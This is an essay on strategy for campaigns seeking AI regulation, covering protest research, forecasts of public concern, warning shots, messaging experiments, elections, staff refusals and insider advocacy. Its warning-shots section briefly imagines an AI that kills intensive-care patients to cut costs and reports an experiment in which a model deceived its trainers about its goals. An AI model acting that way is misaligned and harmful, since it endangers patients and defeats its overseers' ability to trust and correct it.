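The rule comes from campaigns that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. A regime may collapse when soldiers and officials refuse orders, which they are more likely to do when a protest is so large that it includes their relatives and neighbors. An elected government deciding whether to pass an AI law can lose votes or donors, but its police are very unlikely to refuse orders over an issue like model testing. Chenoweth later identified exceptions to the rule, including Bahrain, where the government survived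 a 2011 uprising that passed the threshold.

Movements seeking laws have succeeded without mobilizing 3.5% of the population, and reaching that share has not always been enough. The March on Washington drew about 0.1% of Americans in 1963, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the next year. The Hague march against nuclear missiles drew nearly 4% of the Dutch population in 1983, but the government accepted the missiles two years later. The 3.5% figure is therefore a poor target for AI campaigners, and failing to reach it should not discourage them much.

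### How much of the result did protest cause?

The interval estimate measures how soon a law passed after a takeoff, but some of those laws would have passed anyway. Harrison, who also wrote *Go Mobilize*, the study of the GM campaign, tried to estimate the protests' effect on each outcome by subtracting its chance of happening without protests from its chance with them.

| Outcome | Increase in its chance due to protest |
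|---|---|
| Specific British emissions policies, 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Cancellation of Harvard's sunlight experiment | 30–60 points |
| Europe's halt on new GM crops | 30–50 points |
| Reagan's shift on the arms race | 20–40 points |
| Germany's nuclear phaseout, 2011–2023 | 10–30 points |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 points |
| Arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 points |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 points |

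These are one person's judgments after two to four hours of research on each case. Harrison looked for cases where protest might have mattered, so the selection problem applies here too. The British range looks especially generous, since Harrison says the protests brought the net-zero pledge forward by only one to three years.

Even so, the ranges are modest. The movements in the table had four main policy results: the British climate policies, the GM halt, the German phaseout and the arms treaties. Adding up their ranges suggests that between 0.85 and 1.65 of the four would probably not have happened without protest. A campaign that raises the chance of an AI law by 20 to 40 percentage points would be doing about as well as these movements did. If powerful systems arrive soon, bringing a law forward by a year or two would also be worth more for AI than for most issues.

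### Forecasts already made

We can now check several forecasts of public reaction to AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagined a protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, driven by fear of losing jobs. By early December, the largest crowd in news reports was the 1,000 in London, who were mainly worried about safety. Unless a much larger march takes place before the end of the year, the scenario's figure will have been about ten times too high.

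Forecasters made a similar mistake about Gallup's question. The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The answer would be the average of Gallup's four latest polls, according to Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a play-money prediction market on a version of the question. The figure was about 0.4% when the survey opened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was 2% and the result was 0.625%, or seven or eight people in a sample of 1,200.

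The median forecasts of the survey's 421 participants were close on most technical benchmarks, though they underestimated the leading companies' revenue by almost half. Three-quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. They may have expected the public to become alarmed because they were alarmed themselves. Some who forecast more than 5% thought that job losses and safety fears would make attention spike. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the project's own staff did better than most on this question, expecting salience to rise more slowly.

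Other forecasters were more cautious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the last estimate for *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15%. Manifold's traders spread their bets widely and at one point gave a 34% chance to a result above 2%.

Metaculus also has a forecast for January 2028 that counts AI and technology together. It fell from 19.3% in August 2025 to 11.7% by July 2026. Forecasters who argued for a low figure pointed out that the public was focused on the economy, immigration and the government, and that three years of AI news had barely moved Gallup's number. They also noted that even the biggest issues are named by a modest share of people. In September 2026, 13% named inflation and 10% immigration, according to Gallup, so 11.7% would put AI among the country's leading problems.

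AI's share would have to double every four and a half months to go from 1% in September 2026 to the Metaculus figure of 11.7% in January 2028. The environment's share doubled about every seven months after 1968, and the share for civil rights doubled about every two months in early 1963. At the environment's pace, AI would reach about 5%. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 3.2 times too high, and if the Metaculus figure is too high by the same factor, AI would reach just under 4%. A result of 4 or 5% therefore seems more likely than 11.7%, though a disaster or a wave of layoffs could push it far higher.

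The boldest forecast comes from *The Coming AI Backlash*, in which Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, while admitting that most Americans would find this absurd. McGuire argues that AI's capabilities have doubled about every four months since 2024 and that the leading models will be 250 times more capable by the election. Job losses, hacking, surveillance and autonomous weapons would then affect voters personally.

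But AI's salience has not kept pace with its capabilities so far. At McGuire's rate, capabilities grew about ninetyfold between the middle of 2024 and September 2026, while mentions of AI in Gallup's poll rose from roughly 0.45% to 1%. McGuire could reply that voters react to harm rather than technical progress, and that most of the harm is still to come. That is plausible, since concern jumped suddenly in past movements. Still, the largest category in September's poll, the government and poor leadership, stood at 30%. To match that by November 2028, mentions of AI would have to double about every five months for more than two years. Mentions of the environment grew more slowly than that and began to fall after about two years.

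Prediction market traders were less confident than McGuire. In December 2025, a market listed as related to Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* put the chance that AI would be a top-three issue for voters in 2028 at 50%. By May 2026, Manifold traders gave a 60% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion on Gallup's question that year. That is a low threshold, because only 1% of Americans named abortion in September 2026, the same share that named technology.

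## Which ways of mobilizing people work within a few years

A campaign that wants a binding AI law before the end of 2027 has about a year, so its choice of method depends on how soon each method can affect a government or a company, and on whether anyone has already done the preparation. Elections fall on fixed dates, unions take years to build, and disasters are unpredictable, so waiting for them suits a movement with twenty years better than a campaign with one.

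### Trigger events and warning shots

Many people in AI safety expect governments to do little until AI causes a disaster that humanity survives, which they call a "warning shot". Some even hope for one. That expectation has some basis, since Germany's parliament voted to close the country's reactors sixteen weeks after the Fukushima accident.

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) of PauseAI's American branch calls it a fantasy that an AI disaster will mobilize the public by itself. For example, an AI that runs hospital equipment might conclude that costs and suffering would fall if intensive-care patients died, and kill several thousand of them. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the cause, most of the public would have moved on. Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people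 already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognize it quickly, and know what to do next.

Elmore thinks experts have already wasted a few warnings. They used to agree that they would want to halt AI development if a model deceived its trainers about its goals. When an experiment at Anthropic found a model doing this, they argued about whether it counted, and the public got used to chatbots that lie.

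*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a longer list of conditions. The event has to be likely, shocking, sudden and unexpected, and it has to come early enough to leave time for a response. People have to blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and somebody has to have a policy ready. The disasters that campaigners usually mention are each weak on at least one of these conditions.

| Possible event | Why it might not lead to limits on AI |
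|---|---|
| A pandemic that somebody designed with AI | Investigators may never prove AI's role, and doctors would want AI to help fight the disease |
| AI directing military operations | Armies adopt it gradually and partly in secret, and success makes them want more |
| Armed robots facing a crowd | People may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| A cyberattack on power or water supplies | Governments may buy more AI for defense, or blame a foreign enemy |

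Even a terrible event may change little. Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. People seem to respond most to disruption they can feel. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security field noticed. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of an American fuel pipeline. They damaged nothing physical, but drivers queued for gasoline and the White House intervened.

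David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded a nonprofit that educates the public about AI, argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that the world can act on AI risk without a disaster happening first. In Krueger's experience, concern has been growing for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. Job losses could also create the political will to act. But Krueger's main argument is that people compare AI with the wrong risks. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating something, because the disaster was unlikely to kill them. A single AI failure could kill everyone, so politicians who understood this would treat the risk like a possible war. Krueger's example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

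Nuclear weapons are a poor example for Krueger's purpose. The first governments to understand them raced to build them. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted disarmament, but they did not agree to a binding limit on testing until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. Europe's halt on GM crops is better evidence that a movement can win without a disaster of its own, although the BSE scandal helped. Politicians also reacted within days to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which harmed nobody.

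Trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist, according to the Waging Nonviolence article from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest. PauseAI is trying to build such a movement by having organizers train more organizers, as da Rui and Fournes explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those who went had more friends among the other volunteers and more organizing experience than those who didn't.

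Building that kind of network is slow. After three years, PauseAI had chapters or volunteers in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000. It hopes to reach a critical mass in another two to three years, which could be too late on the AI Futures Project's timeline.

Some protests have grown without years of small marches beforehand. In January 2012, thousands of websites went dark for a day to protest against SOPA, an American copyright bill, and Congress shelved it within days. But those websites already had audiences of millions, and the protesters had the support of large technology companies, some of which are now the targets of protests about AI.

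*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is working out what to do when a warning shot comes. A small team could do some of this work in a few months by drafting a bill, choosing spokespeople and agreeing on a demand.

### Jobs and children, or extinction?

A campaign can grow faster by joining people who are already angry about a more immediate problem, such as layoffs or chatbots that harm children. The AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* argues for this approach because AI has to matter to people as something that affects their material lives. Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to mention extinction at all.

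In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each of 1,063 Americans then saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one by one tend to rate them all highly.

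Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage most with things they can connect to their own lives. The nuclear freeze campaign is hard to explain this way, because fear of mass death brought enough people to fill Central Park in 1982. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and remembered the Second World War. Those memories explain only part of the turnout, since most Americans in 1982 had been born after the war.

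The test is good evidence of how the themes rank, but weaker evidence of anything else. A message about extinction could move many people and still rank last if the others moved more. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one could lower its score, as a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality did for mental health. Although jobs ranked first, people in focus groups rarely saw their own job as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

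In a March 2026 experiment, Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Damage to the environment mobilized people most. On an index that sets its score at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The American and British studies differ on jobs, but extinction came last in both.

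Other evidence suggests that plain talk about extinction does persuade people. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from a physicist and the audience for 48. Among the 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe rose from about 50% to about 70% (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

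That jump overstates the effect, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average estimate rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their answers most. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

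The audience was also unusual, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, and the speaker helped write the study. Above all, the study measured what people believed just after the talk and did not test whether they would act on those beliefs.

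ControlAI's results are harder to dismiss because the people it persuaded acted publicly. A team of three talked to British parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred, from several parties, to back AI safety measures. But legislators are not typical of the public, because their job includes considering remote problems and a campaigner can spend an hour with each of them. A signature also carries much less political risk for a legislator than a vote against the government.

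Together, these findings suggest that arguments about extinction can persuade people who spend an hour on them, but do badly as short messages competing with messages about jobs and children. Campaigners also do not have to choose one message for every audience. In experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about nearer harms.

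A concrete story may also help. In the experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a fictional account of one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI was the most compelling text, ahead of real news reports. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

A coalition on nearer harms can start quickly because much of it already exists. By the spring of 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers. Getting from there to rules on advanced AI could take much longer. Molly Russell, a British teenager, died in 2017 after Instagram showed her harmful material, and her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act. The act covers far more than the harm that inspired it, but Parliament did not pass it until 2023.

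### Elections and their calendar

Candidates know the date of an election years ahead, so a movement can influence them before anyone votes. But elections may come too late for campaigners who expect powerful AI soon. The next regular US congressional election is in November 2028, with primaries beginning early that year. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that beats top human experts may arrive before 2028, which would be before any of those votes. Britain's next general election could be as late as August 2029.

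Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, elects its whole legislature in November 2027. Before then, towns can vote on how their land is used.

A ballot measure can also produce a law before the vote. In 2018 Californian campaigners gathered enough signatures to put a strict data privacy measure on the November ballot, and offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a privacy law instead. The legislature did so within a week. Voters strengthened the law two years later, and about twenty states have since passed similar ones. A measure on AI testing could give a state legislature the same kind of deadline, though most states that allow such measures hold them only in even years.

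Money probably buys the most influence over questions that few voters notice, so a public fight reduces the industry's financial advantage, which is the usual objection to fighting elections. Transformer reported in the spring of 2026 that Leading the Future, the industry's network of super PACs, had raised more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. Even the lower figure is at least 125 times what PauseAI had spent in three years. But the network lost its competitive races in November, and Anthropic's money supported the other side.

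Primaries suit a small movement better than general elections because fewer people vote in them, so a few thousand committed voters can matter. But the movement would first need those voters. AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in November, so a candidate for 2028 has little reason yet to fear losing a primary over it.

### Strikes and refusals at work

Workers can act faster than voters because companies depend on them every day. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, partly to stop studios from using AI to write scripts and copy performers' likenesses. The writers stayed out for almost five months and won limits on AI use. They could do this because their union was ninety years old and their contract had just expired.

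Most staff at AI companies have no union, but they are hard to replace and their employers compete for them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. They were defending their chief executive, and many had shares whose value depended on the company. It is much less certain that as many would threaten to leave to slow the company down.

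Protests by Google's staff led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. The project continued without Google, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reports that an estimated 80,000 American military personnel now use the Maven system.

The main objection to refusing work is that someone else will do it. A researcher who resigns also gives up any influence inside the company. Supporters can reply that a resignation informs the public. Three General Electric engineers who resigned in 1976 helped opponents of nuclear power in California, and Coxon reached far more people than any AI protest has. Staff at several companies could also refuse together, which would address the worry that a competitor will do the work, at least within one country.

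Such a refusal could take effect within days. But if companies come to rely on automated researchers, as the AI Futures Project expects, their human staff will lose this leverage just when they might most want to use it.

### Disruption and the radical flank

Disruptive protest needs fewer people than a march. Extinction Rebellion blocked central London less than six months after its public launch. Disruption probably makes people dislike the protesters, and researchers have studied whether it also hurts the protesters' cause.

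In Britain, Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the group, and the group itself said it had failed. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. This is a case study, so it cannot rule out other causes, such as the sharp rise in energy prices that winter, which also gave people a reason to think about insulation.

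*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, used experiments to isolate how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. The 2,772 participants answered questions about campaigns for animals and the climate. Some read about a moderate group alongside a radical one, and others read about the same moderate group alongside another moderate one. The moderate group won more support alongside radicals who used tactics such as destroying property, because they made it look reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

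Other studies have found the same mixture of gains and losses. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomized trial in which some Britons read a news article about disruptive climate protests. The readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem and slightly more likely to support climate policies, but less likely to call themselves environmentalists. Their concern about climate change did not measurably change. People who have just read about the environment are more likely to name it as a problem, so that effect may fade within days. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (DeWeerdt, 2025) reports a similar finding by an Australian team that extreme protests may raise concern about the climate while turning people against the group responsible.

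Disruption therefore seems to increase an issue's salience, which the AI movement lacks, but to do little for a movement's popularity. Omar Wasow found that violence cost the civil rights movement's allies votes, and the AI movement has already had a violent incident, a firebomb at Altman's house.

Careless language is also a risk. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying people should burn down the AI companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. PauseAI's rule is to immediately disown anyone who advocates violence, and da Rui and Fournes say the damage is "catastrophic" if a movement reacts too slowly. Transformer points out that decades of alarming messages about the climate have not led to many attacks on oil executives, and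 argues that a movement gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but a movement whose members believe everyone is about to die may attract more people who think violence is justified.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that safety campaigners should not build a popular movement.

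Leicht argues that the right AI policy keeps changing and that a movement cannot change its demands to keep up. Campaigners once wanted to pause AI development at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, or to regulate models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Both demands would be unworkable now, but supporters who joined for one demand may see a new one as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united very different people around a single aim but could not move them on to another afterwards.

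A movement to reduce AI risk also cannot easily tell whether it is winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits. Some apparent victories, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use, could even make things worse.

A movement without a clear measure of success is easy to take over. Leicht expects people to join because they dislike technology companies or worry about jobs and the environment, and he expects these concerns to crowd out safety. Politicians could then satisfy the demand for "AI regulation" with laws that do nothing about the worst dangers.

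Leicht also fears that a donor-funded movement would weaken the influence safety advocates already have. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed that public opposition to it was genuine. If donors who care about AI safety pay to build a movement, their critics can call all such opposition artificial. Experts would lose credibility too, since most people know little about AI safety and would judge it by its most extreme protesters. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart, which is harder when they share donors.

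Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a stake in one issue, such as artists on copyright. For Leicht, the example to follow is Encode, which has combined youth activism with work on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

To handle changing policies, PauseAI keeps one simple demand, a pause under an international treaty, and leaves the details to experts. Da Rui and Fournes say they would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared. They think a group of voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety law. They recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

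To avoid being taken over, PauseAI has its national chapters sign a charter and can withdraw their right to use its name. These rules can keep a chapter from drifting away from PauseAI's aims, but a larger movement could still form around some other demand.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. Rogers said the climate movement's many factions disagree about a great deal but share the aim of slowing and reversing warming. The groups worried about AI have no shared aim. Rogers suggested that they meet regularly to find one, but was unsure whether they could.

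Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies on more practical grounds that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that the people who have organized by then will shape it. McCoy argues that if safety advocates stay away, lawmakers will leave out the advocates' concerns.

The history of the nuclear freeze supports Leicht on one important point. The freeze was also a simple and popular demand, and the House of Representatives responded with a resolution that stopped no weapons. Politicians could respond to PauseAI's demand in the same way. That demand also has less support than the freeze did, since just under half of Americans wanted a pause in September's Politico poll. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which disputes Leicht's argument, reports that Leicht doubted in a later essay that a pause would ever appeal to centrist politicians.

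But the advice not to build a movement is partly out of date. Opponents of data centers have already built one, largely without safety donors, and won nearly all of November's local votes. Writers have also already called the safety protests artificial, though only a few hundred people had marched. Safety advocates can still decide whether to work with the larger movement, but they cannot prevent it by not taking part. Leicht's narrow groups could work with it on particular laws without taking responsibility for all its demands.

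### Insider advocacy

Experts who talk to officials have produced the fastest results so far. President Biden's executive order on AI came eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, before any sizable protest movement existed. At about the same time, Britain set up an institute to test advanced models and recruited researchers from leading companies. Other countries copied it. Safety researchers inside the companies won computing power for their work.

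The method needs few people and little publicity, and it can even produce international agreement. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong popular movement behind it. Unlike AI, however, human cloning had few companies with billions of dollars invested in it.

Its results are also easy to undo. President Trump rescinded Biden's order within fifteen months of its signing, and few voters noticed. Transformer also describes a worry about "safetywashing", in which companies use their safety researchers to look responsible while building ever more powerful models. Moderation does not always help, either. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and undergo audits. AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

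Public pressure does not make a policy permanent. Germany's government extended the lives of its nuclear reactors in 2010 despite a strong antinuclear movement, though the extension lasted less than a year. Biden's executive order on AI had no movement to defend it. Britain's AI testing institute had none either, but it has survived a change of government, perhaps because it costs little and imposes no restrictions.

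The two approaches reinforce each other most when they are used at the same time, as they were before the American pollution laws and the test ban. Insiders can write a law in months, but they may wait years for someone else to give politicians a reason to pass it.

### Which methods could work soonest

The times below run from December 2026 to the first effect on a company or government. They are rough judgments based on the cases above, and a first effect may be much smaller than a national law.

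| Method | Likely lead time | Does the groundwork exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint refusal by AI company staff | Days, once they agree | No: individuals have resigned, but there is no organization across companies |
| Insider advocacy | Months | Yes: experts, draft bills and friendly legislators |
| Nonviolent disruption | About six months | Barely: a few small groups, with few people ready to face arrest |
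| Local votes and coalitions on nearer harms | Six months to two years | Yes for data centers, much less for jobs and children |
| Elections to Congress | Early 2028 at the soonest | Partly: money, but few voters who put AI first |
| Mass protest after a trigger event | Weeks after the event, but two to three years to build the network | No: too few local chapters |
| Strikes across many industries | Several years, outside industries with strong unions | Only in a few, such as film |

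On the shortest timelines, only the first four approaches could matter, and staff refusal depends on people who have not yet organized. Insider advocacy and local data center campaigns are the two that could start immediately. The insiders have bills on advanced AI but few voters behind them. The local groups do have voters, though they mostly care about electricity and land. A campaign that persuaded even some of these groups to support a testing law would not have to build its own network first.

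If powerful AI takes ten years or more to arrive, the ranking of these methods changes. Local chapters and unions would then be worth the effort, since they would have time to grow and would still exist after a trigger event. Joint refusal by staff might no longer work by then, because companies would need fewer employees.
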